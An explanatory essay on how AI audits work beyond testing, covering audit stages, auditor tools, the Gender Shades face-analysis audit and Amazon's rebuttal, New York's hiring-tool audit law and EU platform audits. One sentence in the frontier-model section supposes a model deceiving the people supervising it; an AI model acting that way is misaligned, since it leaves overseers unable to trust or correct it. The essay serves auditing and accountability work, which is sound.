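# The Work of an AI Audit Beyond Running the Evaluations

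## What an AI audit involves besides testing

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated claims or standards, and it produces conclusions that other people can rely on. An evaluation is a narrower test or measurement of what a model or system does, such as how often it misreads a face or what share of dangerous requests it refuses. Most audits include evaluations, but someone also has to choose what to examine, find out which harms matter, keep the evidence, answer the developer's objections, get the results to people who can act on them, and check whether the developer fixed anything.

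People in the field use these terms loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, gives the example of red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to make it misbehave. Some red-teaming exercises look for harms that nobody foresaw, which calls for a broad mix of testers with few restrictions. Others check whether a particular safeguard holds, and a few specialists with a fixed protocol may do that better. An organisation that has not decided which kind it wants can easily pay for the wrong one.

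*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment against articulated expectations. Readers need the expectations to judge whether a refusal rate of 94% is good or bad, and without independence they have only the developer's word for it. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of the leading AI developers, says audits also require deep access to non-public information. Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusions justify, and it can be low even when every number is correct.

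A third-party auditor is an examiner who is neither the developer nor its customer. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, reserves the term for journalists, independent researchers and others with no contractual relationship to the company they examine. The AI industry also uses it for organisations that sign an agreement with the developer and are sometimes paid by it, so the term does not imply full independence. Readers have trouble telling these arrangements apart. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field of AI auditing, and warned that outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its product has been audited, whoever the auditor was.

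A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is currently among the most capable, so the best models of 2023 no longer qualify.

### How a correct test can leave an audit worthless

Suppose a hospital wants to let patients ask a chatbot about their medicines. The chatbot's developer hires an auditor, who asks it 2,000 dosage questions and gets dangerous answers to 20. The count is correct, and anyone who repeated the test would find about the same 1% rate.

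But the auditor asked every question in English, and a third of the hospital's patients write in Spanish. The auditor also kept the score but not the answers, so nobody can check the developer's objection that half of the 20 were harmless. The report goes to the developer's lawyers but not to the hospital's pharmacists. Two months later the developer announces that a new filter has solved the problem, and nobody asks the chatbot the questions again. Any one of these failures could make the 1% useless to a patient, even if it was measured correctly.

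Researchers have treated testing as one stage among several since at least 2020. In that year Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a framework for audits that a company runs on its own products before release. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and set out five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors read the product's requirements and ask what its use could do to people.
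2. Mapping: they work out who built which part and who has a stake in the result, and begin a list of ways in which the product could fail.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the product team should have kept, such as descriptions of the training data and of the model's intended uses.
4. Testing: they try the system out, including on inputs chosen to break it.
5. Reflection: they weigh the results against the expectations from the scoping stage, draw up a plan for reducing the risks, and write the summary report.

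In this framework, the auditor works for the company. An internal auditor has access to documents, colleagues to question and a chance to stop the launch, all of which an outsider lacks, but people outside the company have less reason to believe the result. Some of the work is much more demanding for an external auditor. The developer may dispute the findings in public, and after the audit ends, the auditor may have no way to find out what the developer changed.

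### The six tasks in order

The scope of an audit is the questions, systems, dates and risks it covers and excludes. An auditor sets it based on the developer's claims, any law or standard that applies, the budget, and what is already known about the system. For a frontier model, the claims may be in a risk report, where the developer argues how large a risk its models pose and why. Scoping should produce a written plan that names the exact version of the model. When the audit is done under a contract, the developer usually has final say over the plan because it can refuse to sign. When the law requires an audit, the statute sets the scope. A journalist working without a contract chooses the questions alone.

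Bogen arranged the possible scopes in four steps, from broad to narrow. In the hospital, an exploratory inquiry would cover anything that could go wrong for patients, with no fixed list. A structured inquiry would follow an agreed taxonomy of harms. A focused inquiry would examine a single harm, such as overdoses, by several methods, and a specific one would measure overdoses with a defined benchmark or against a set threshold. Narrower inquiries are better at forcing action, because a number above a threshold can block a sale or trigger a compulsory repair, but they only cover harms that somebody has already thought of. Bogen therefore advised against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry, and also asked evaluators to decide before the test which result would count as a concern.

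On this account, an audit's independence and its breadth vary separately. Independence depends on whether the developer controls which systems the auditor examines, what the auditor may ask about them, and how much of the answer is made public. A very narrow test by the developer's own staff can still be useful to the developer, but it gives everyone else less assurance.

Harms discovery means finding out which harms occur or could occur before deciding what to test. It overlaps with scoping, and an auditor may well have to revise the scope after learning something new. The auditor draws on complaints, databases of past incidents, and conversations with people who use the system or are affected by its decisions. At a hospital, for example, an afternoon at the front desk could be enough to discover that some patients speak Spanish. The auditor then ranks the harms worth testing for and describes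 who suffers each one and how. The auditor normally chooses the method, but the developer holds the complaint records and may be the only party that knows where customers use the system.

To gather evidence, an auditor first needs access to things such as the model, internal documents, logs and staff. This access ranges from that of an ordinary customer to that of an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works in the developer's offices with nearly the same access as staff. The auditor should keep a record that someone outside the audit could check, including the questions, the full answers, the model version, the settings and the reason for each scoring decision. If the system is an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools as it goes), the basic unit of evidence is the transcript, which records the agent's actions in one run and sometimes its written reasoning.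 The developer decides what access to give and how long to keep its own logs, while the auditor keeps the audit's files unless the contract requires the auditor to return or delete them.

An audit finding is a conclusion together with the evidence for it. Developers often answer with a rebuttal that disputes the finding, its method or its meaning. Good auditors want this reply before they publish, because the developer knows the system better than they do and will catch real mistakes. After reviewing the rebuttal, the auditor keeps, corrects or drops the draft finding. Ideally, any finding that is published has the developer's objection printed beside it.

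The danger of giving a developer the right to reply to an audit report is that it can become a right to rewrite the report. Redaction is the removal of material from a report before publication, usually at the developer's request. It can be justified, for example when the material is a working method for getting past a safeguard. Editorial control is the power to change or block the auditor's public conclusions. A report can leave out the method and still say that the safeguard failed. In practice, who wins a dispute over such changes often depends on the contract, which both sides signed before the dispute arose.

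Auditors also have to present their findings in a form each reader can use. Engineers need the failing cases, a regulator may need the confidential annex, and a hospital pharmacist needs two pages in plain language. If the auditor has signed a nondisclosure agreement, the developer controls who receives which findings. Otherwise, the auditor can publish freely but bears the legal risk alone.

Remediation is the set of changes a developer makes in response to a finding. To track it, an auditor starts from the original finding and the developer's account of the repair, then re-tests the changed system to see whether the repair worked. The re-test needs new questions as well as the old ones, because a developer who has seen 20 bad answers might fix only those 20. The developer has more power over this task than over any other, since it makes the repair, chooses the date, and decides whether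 the auditor gets back in. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, includes a survey of 152 people in which more than 65% called accountability an unmet need in their audit work. The survey defined accountability as a commitment by the audited party to address the problems within a set time.

### Where the tools are

Counting the tools available for each of these tasks is one way to see which ones the field has prepared for. Victor Ojewale, a researcher at Brown University, and colleagues interviewed 35 people who carry out AI audits, including journalists, government auditors, civil society staff and technology company employees. They also collected 435 tools (390 in an earlier version of the study) and sorted them into seven stages of audit work. They defined "tool" broadly, to include software libraries, checklists, incident databases and statements of principles.

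| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems to examine and harms to look for | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Set the principles and norms that guide the audit | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Query a model or its data through a channel that the operator provides | 13 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the operator's help | 43 |
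| Performance analysis | Measure and explain what the system does | 126 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organise, campaign or sue in response to the results | 14 |

Standards and performance analysis account for 320 of the 435 tools, or nearly three quarters. Both of the communication tools visualize datasets. Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry of audit reports. There is no separate stage for defending a finding against the developer or for checking a repair, though some of the monitoring software under performance analysis would help with a re-test.

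The categories with the most tools offer less than their numbers suggest. About 75 of the standards tools are statements of principle, and only 8% of the category includes any code or data. Interviewees found much of it too vague to work from. One said that companies struggle with what they should even do, and an auditor from civil society wanted guidance on the parts of an audit that have nothing to do with fairness. The performance tools focus heavily on fairness metrics and methods for explaining a model's output, and often don't address whether the system works at all. There was no tool for one of the most laborious jobs, which was finding out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and whether it made sense to join them. For one government auditor, this was 90% of the work.

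A count like this is a crude measure, because one good library can serve thousands of auditors, and explaining a result to a pharmacist depends more on a writer than on software. Having only two communication tools does not prove that auditors communicate badly. The interviews are better evidence on that point. One interviewee had seen an audited party block the publication of results, and another had seen one narrow the scope unduly. Auditors also named barriers that no tool would remove, above all a lack of funding. One said of designing audits, "It should be as important to design the consequences and penalties." The interviewers sorted the answers into the seven stages afterwards instead of asking about the stages directly, so the list of stages is less likely to have prompted the complaints.

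The sample was mostly Western and in English, and Ojewale and colleagues gathered it in 2022 and 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. They searched public listings, so the sample leaves out whatever the large developers had built for themselves and never advertised. The findings therefore apply better to audits of social media feeds, hiring software and face recognition than to an examination of a frontier developer in 2026. Ojewale repeated the diagnosis in a 2025 talk, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, and added that the evaluation tools themselves often work in only one language. Ojewale and collaborators built tests in six languages and found that large language models were markedly less reliable in some than in others. Real auditors using standard tools can therefore make the invented hospital's mistake.

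### Inside access as a help or a trap

The interviewees disagreed about access, and several wanted more of it. An auditor from civil society wanted a way to force companies to hand over data, and observed that those who get access tend to be "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Another wanted to run controlled experiments on data supplied by the platforms, but said that access was shrinking because Reddit had begun to charge for its API and Twitter's prices had become extremely high. When companies did provide data, auditors reported that the companies often left out key details, such as how they had sampled the data or which version of the model had produced it. Some companies also required auditors to disclose in advance what they meant to study, which gives a company time to prepare.

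A journalist among the 35 interviewees disagreed, saying "Inside access can actually be a trap" because the view from inside is so limited. The journalist argued that a system's outputs are what affect people's lives, and anyone can study those from outside. But the journalist still wanted the law to require an "inspectability API", a standard interface through which researchers could try out different user profiles and locations on any platform. The objection was therefore mainly to access on the company's terms.

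Working from outside has its own difficulties. Auditors who use programs to copy data from websites said the programs break all the time. They also face legal risk, since breaking a platform's terms of service may be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which has no clear exemption for research in the public interest. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who ran Ad Observer, a tool that let volunteers donate records of the advertisements they saw. Facebook at first suggested that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, but backed down from that claim when the Commission called it inaccurate.

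The journalist seems right about products that the public already uses, where the harm shows in the outputs and an outsider can collect enough of them. The argument does not apply to a model that a developer has not released, or to what the developer's staff did after an internal warning, because there are no public outputs to collect. To answer such questions, an auditor has to accept access on somebody's terms, and readers need to see those terms to judge how far to trust the answer.

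## The Gender Shades audit of face analysis software and its follow-up

*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), audited software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The auditors had the same access as an ordinary customer and no contract with the companies, so the AI Now Institute uses it as an example of a third-party audit in the strict sense. Six months after publication, Buolamwini and another researcher repeated the test to see what the companies had changed. With this follow-up, the audit is an early case in which a reader can follow all six audit tasks from start to finish.

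Buolamwini came across the problem by accident while she was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, building an art installation in which people steered coloured patterns on a wall by moving their heads. The commercial face-tracking program it used worked badly for people with darker skin, so the team had to have a lighter-skinned member demonstrate it in public, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photos of herself to several commercial programs. Some did not detect a face, and those that did consistently got her gender wrong.

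### Three companies, four groups and 1,270 faces

Buolamwini and Gebru needed a scope they could measure, because one person's bad experience doesn't show how common a failure is. They chose gender classification, which is easy to score because every company in the study treated it as a choice between two answers. They picked Microsoft and IBM because both had large shares of the market for machine learning services and offered public demonstrations. They added Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier research had found that face recognition systems built in Asia and in the West each did better on the local population. They left out Google, which had no public gender classifier at the time.

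Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race because people called Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones, and racial categories vary between countries. Skin tone also affects how well a face is photographed, since default camera settings expose lighter skin better. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", partly because a label based on a photograph could easily be off by one type. They divided each of these categories by gender, which gave four groups.

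The auditors built their own image set because the existing ones had too few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government set made to be geographically diverse, only about 22 of 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a program could fail on every one of them and still score above 95%. The new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, held official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The auditors chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose people mostly had dark skin or mostly had light skin. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set. Using these portraits avoided some of the privacy problems of collecting faces, because politicians are public figures and their governments had posted the photos under permissive licences.

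Official portraits are also an easy test, since the subjects face the camera in fairly steady light. In April and May 2017 the three products made these errors on them:

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

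A single accuracy figure would have hidden most of this, because all three products were correct on between 87.9% and 93.7% of the whole set. On women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the products were wrong nearly 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Worse photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the errors, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were of consistently good quality and a fifth of the members had lighter skin. Microsoft's software made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This mostly rules out photo quality as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. The auditors suggested that face shape or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, might be part of the cause if the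 training data had contained too few examples of them.

### Telling the companies first

The auditors sent the paper, with the companies' names left out, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 19 December 2017. *The New York Times* reported the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference two weeks later. The procedure resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for a reply or a repair, and then publishes the flaw even if the maker has done nothing.

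The companies had 52 days to object but no control over the text. IBM used the time to send results for an updated product, and Buolamwini presented them beside her own. Naming three rivals put pressure on each of them, since a company that did nothing risked looking worse than a competitor that had fixed the problem. The auditors also made a video, a website and visual summaries for people who would not read a conference paper.

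The two auditors were not entirely independent of the companies they tested. Gebru did the work as a Stanford student but had joined Microsoft Research by the time the paper appeared, and Microsoft performed best of the three companies. The paper lists her affiliation on its first page and describes the test in enough detail for others to repeat it, so readers didn't have to take the ranking on trust.

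### The second test

On 21 August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then at the University of Toronto, and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through new versions of the three products. They also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out: Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small face recognition firm. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini 2019) reported large improvements at the three companies named in the first audit and high error rates at Amazon and Kairos.

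| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. At the three companies, error rates fell by 9.7 to 18.7 percentage points on female faces and by 0.2 to 5.2 on male faces. Results for lighter-skinned men improved least because the software already made hardly any errors on their faces. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at all five companies.

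The second test left out any face that the software failed to detect, so the gains and remaining errors in the table don't measure detection failures. Such a failure was what first made Buolamwini curious.

### How much credit the audit deserves

To measure what an audit achieved, it isn't enough to test a product before and after. Face software was improving quickly in those years, and some of the gain would have come anyway. The usual remedy is a comparison group that nobody audited, tested at the same two times. The effect of the audit is then estimated as the improvement at the audited companies minus the improvement at the others:

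effect = (audited before − audited after) − (unaudited before − unaudited after)

IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 34.7% to 17.0%, a drop of 17.7 points. Nobody can calculate the comparable change at Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, because Raji and Buolamwini tested them only once. Amazon's error rate for this group was 31% in the follow-up. If it had also been 31% in 2017, Amazon had not improved, and much more of IBM's gain could be credited to the audit. If it had been 49%, Amazon improved about as much as IBM without having been named.

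The named companies probably did improve faster than Amazon and Kairos, which limits the second explanation. If Amazon had matched Microsoft's gain, its error rate on darker-skinned women would have been about 51% in 2017. If it had matched Face++'s gain, the rate would have been 62%. Software that does worse than a coin toss is possible but unlikely. Kairos's error rate would have been between 40% and 53%, which is also higher than any the first audit found for darker-skinned women as a group.

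It is still unclear why the companies updated their software. Ruchir Puri of IBM told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight to nine months, and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. If so, IBM started about half a year before it received the paper. But Puri also said that IBM had taken up Buolamwini's questions directly and tested the model on her benchmark, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The audit may have had more influence on what IBM measured and when it released the model than on whether it built one.

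The comparison group was also exposed to publicity about the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos partly because its founder had publicly discussed the audit, and anyone at Amazon could have read about it in the newspaper. If the publicity led these two companies to improve their software too, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

Reusing the same portraits was another weakness, since a company could have tuned its software to them. The auditors later wrote that they had not shared the portraits with any company between the two tests, but a footnote in the 2018 paper offers the set for download, and the paper gives enough detail to rebuild it, as IBM had done for its own test. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) later tested Amazon's and Microsoft's software on the portraits. It found Amazon's software at least 96.7% accurate in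 every group reported, but warned that the images might by then have been used to train commercial products.

*Saving Face* (2020) offers better evidence that the repair went beyond one set of pictures. It tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai on several tasks. On gender classification, Clarifai had notably larger gaps between groups than Amazon and Microsoft, which had already been publicly audited. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai, so there was no earlier measurement to compare with, as was the case when Amazon was first audited. All three companies did worst on guessing age, where Amazon and Clarifai were only slightly better than chance. Age is harder to guess and has more possible answers, so the contrast doesn't prove that companies fix only what auditors test. But it does mean that a good score on gender was no reason to trust the rest of the product.

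### Amazon's objections

Amazon, which had received no favorable result to publish, criticized the test. A day after the results came out, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Three of his objections concerned the measurement.

Wood's first objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong task. Gender classification is a form of facial analysis, which describes a face, while police use facial recognition, which looks for the same person in other pictures. In Rekognition, the two were separate features that used different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, likewise accused journalists of confusing the two.

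A group of researchers who defended Buolamwini that April replied that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other" (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, Associated Press). Buolamwini told Congress that recognition is one of several facial analysis tasks, and that software that only estimates skin tone or gender can still help police profile people (Buolamwini, 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*).

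Amazon was right that a 31% error rate on gender does not mean the software would confuse 31% of darker-skinned women with somebody else, and the researchers invited the objection by describing their targets as facial recognition products. But Amazon sold gender classification as a feature, so its error rate was a legitimate finding about the product. The wider worry about facial recognition also turned out to be reasonable. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 recognition algorithms could tell whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm, and African American women regularly had the highest rates. The finding applied to the industry but did not cover Rekognition, which Amazon said nobody could download for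 testing outside its cloud.

The second objection, raised by Wood, was that the paper did not state its confidence threshold. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon advised police to act only on matches scored at 99% or more. The researchers had counted whichever gender had the higher score, whatever that score was, and they later agreed that future audits should examine the effect of thresholds.

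IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women for its updated product, while the August test found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, which removed the less confident answers from the calculation without making them any more accurate. The 2018 audit had already found that IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a confidence threshold would tend to exclude more of them than of any other group.

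Amazon could therefore fairly ask for the missing detail, but its complaint didn't refute the finding. The recommended 99% threshold was for matching faces in police work, and Wood gave no threshold for Amazon's own test of gender classification. Police also didn't necessarily follow the recommendation. Menegus reported for Gizmodo, in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined*, that the only law enforcement agency Amazon had acknowledged as a customer said it did not use the software as recommended.

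Wood's third objection, that the test used an outdated version, was the strongest. The researchers tested Rekognition in August 2018, Amazon made what it called significant improvements in November, and the results came out in late January 2019. Anyone deciding that month whether to buy Rekognition was reading about a version that Amazon had since replaced. The figures were still accurate for the version customers used in August, but an audit that names a company should also say which version it tested and whether a newer one exists.

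Amazon said it had tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in accuracy on gender. It published neither the images nor the error rates, and sorting people by ethnicity can miss the differences in skin tone that Gender Shades set out to measure. Buolamwini responded to such tests in general terms, telling O'Brien that the public could not rely on companies alone to check their own systems. Later outside tests suggest that Amazon's gender classification had improved, but readers could not have known this from Wood's description in January 2019.

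The two sides also disagreed about who had ignored whom. Wood said the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate. Buolamwini had emailed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, in the summer of 2018, several months before the November update.

At least 25 people signed the letter in her defence, including some at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to Metz and Singer in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* counted 26, including Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. A former insider's support is some evidence that the criticism was technically sound. But the letter also asked Amazon to stop selling the software to police. That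 is a policy judgement, and a researcher could accept every error rate in the study and still disagree with it.

### From error rates to police use

In her testimony of May 2019, Buolamwini asked Congress to halt police use of face recognition until there were rules for it, because even accurate software can serve mass surveillance. She also pointed out that a gap in accuracy of a few percentage points affects many people when a company runs the software on hundreds of millions of faces.

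In June 2020, during nationwide protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until there was a federal law, and Amazon paused police use for at least a year. In May 2021, Amazon extended the pause until further notice. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, found that many of those that restricted the sale or use of face recognition referred to Gender Shades. The audit gave campaigners and legislators a number to quote, but the timing suggests that the companies acted when they did because of the protests. The police use that Amazon suspended was the recognition of suspects, which neither audit had tested.

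*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) still says that exposing the gap pressured companies to act. That is a fair summary, but it omits the harm done by one of the repairs. To make its data more balanced, IBM assembled a million images of faces from photographs uploaded to Flickr. The licences allowed reuse, but the people pictured had never agreed to help train face recognition. An error rate does not measure that harm, so a re-test would have shown only the improvement from the new data.

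### Why a frontier model is harder to audit this way

Buolamwini and Gebru's 1,270 portraits could be reused because every version of the software did the same task, which was to label the face in a portrait male or female. Even so, Amazon's best objection was that it had updated its software between the test and the publication of the results. A frontier model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Its behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and safeguards that the developer puts around it, and the developer can change these without changing the model's name.

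The auditors had assigned each portrait a correct answer beforehand, so they could count the software's errors by group. Their labels were crude, since they inferred gender from names, titles and appearance and had no category for anyone who was neither male nor female. Still, a company could dispute the threshold while agreeing on what counted as an error. With a frontier model, the concern may be that it helps someone build a weapon or deceives the people supervising it. Auditors have to decide what would count as evidence of that, and a developer can contest their decision before considering the results.

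Anyone could open an account and send pictures to these products. The auditors did not need the companies' agreement for either test, so they could choose when to re-test. An outsider can test a publicly sold chatbot in the same way, but not a model that a developer uses only inside the company.

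## Audits required by law: New York hiring tools and large platforms in Europe

Buolamwini and Raji couldn't make Amazon hand over its own test images or explain what it had changed, but a law can compel a company to. Two laws in force do this to very different degrees: New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software for hiring and promotion, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines.

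### New York lets employers decide what is covered

Since July 2023, an employer in New York City that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

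The audit centres on one number, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women to an interview, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

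Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. Coverage therefore depends on how hiring staff use the score, which outsiders can't see. Two employers can rent the same program, and only one may have to get it audited. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's judgment about whether its tool is covered.

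*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave it mostly to the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is hard to get because the law places duties only on employers. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, who keep the training data and the tools' inner workings private.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

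In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices as a job seeker might. For *Null Compliance*, they spent up to 30 minutes on the website of each of 391 employers, drawn largely from those that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fourteen of the audits came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time.

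The study lists seven possible explanations for a missing document, some innocent and some not, so we can't conclude that about 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but keep it private, may have published it where nobody can find it, or may send its notices to candidates by email or post. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law had changed its behavior without producing an audit.

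The compliance rate is the share of covered employers that post an audit, but nobody outside the companies knows how many employers are covered. If all 267 employers used covered tools, about 5% of them complied. If only the 14 that posted audits used such tools, compliance was 100%. The researchers could not distinguish these cases from their search, a problem they named "null compliance". It would also make comparisons over time unreliable, since a rise from 14 audits to 30 could mean that more employers were complying with the law or that more of them had bought the software.

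The published audits are also a poor guide to the tools on the market. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. That may reflect good tools, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also learned that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they couldn't establish why.

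Employers have a motive to hide a bad result. According to the study, the fine for breaking the law is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. The law requires employers to publish their results but sets no passing score, so publishing gives them little legal protection.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched more widely, looking for every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. This count of existing audits is more complete, but it still can't show how many are missing.

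### What the city checked

A regulator with legal powers can do what the students could not, because it can ask an employer which tools it uses and how. In New York this falls to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. *Null Compliance* described the department as having no power to investigate without a complaint. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, came to a different view in a December 2025 review of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department had rarely tried it, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.)

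The department relied on complaints and received very few. To see why, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, and tried to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying, especially since a rejected applicant usually does not know whether the employer used a covered tool.

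The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. These violations were unconfirmed, and one company could account for several, but differences of opinion can't explain so large a gap. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

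All 32 companies were on the list because they had already published an audit. The department therefore checked only employers that had accepted that the law covered them, and learned nothing about those that had not posted an audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the regime as one that often relies on employers to identify themselves. The Comptroller's staff tried another way to find companies that might be using or selling covered tools, searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints.

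The review also found that the department had not followed up on its few enforcement actions to see whether anyone had fixed the problem. The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Its point about resources is fair, but it could not fairly cite a lack of evidence when it had hardly looked where such evidence would be found.

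This may be changing. The department has had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since early 2026, and it has more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. If the department demanded such inventories from employers that post nothing, it would begin to fill in the missing denominator. By contrast, Connecticut's new law, SB5, borrows from New York's and will require notices from October 2027, but no bias audits.

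### In Europe the regulator makes the list

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which companies are covered, rather than leaving it to the companies themselves. It designates every platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and publishes the list. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, counted 28 designated services after the latest additions in August 2026. Because the list is public, anyone could see if one of the 28 failed to publish an audit. Companies still have some influence because they report the user numbers that the Commission uses to decide.

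Article 37 of the Act requires each designated service to undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the details, which cover nearly every task around testing.

The audit covers everything the service must do under the Act, from handling users' complaints to assessing risks to elections, plus any commitments the company has made under the EU's codes of conduct. The company and the auditor list all of these obligations in a written agreement, which the auditor attaches to the report, so the company can't quietly omit a duty it performs badly.

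Auditors have much wider access in Europe than in New York. Before the audit starts, the company must describe its internal controls, decision-making structures and relevant algorithms. It must then give the auditor all the data needed for the audit, including personal data. It must also let the auditor question its staff and access its computer systems, testing environments and premises. The auditor's right of access also covers the company's subcontractors.

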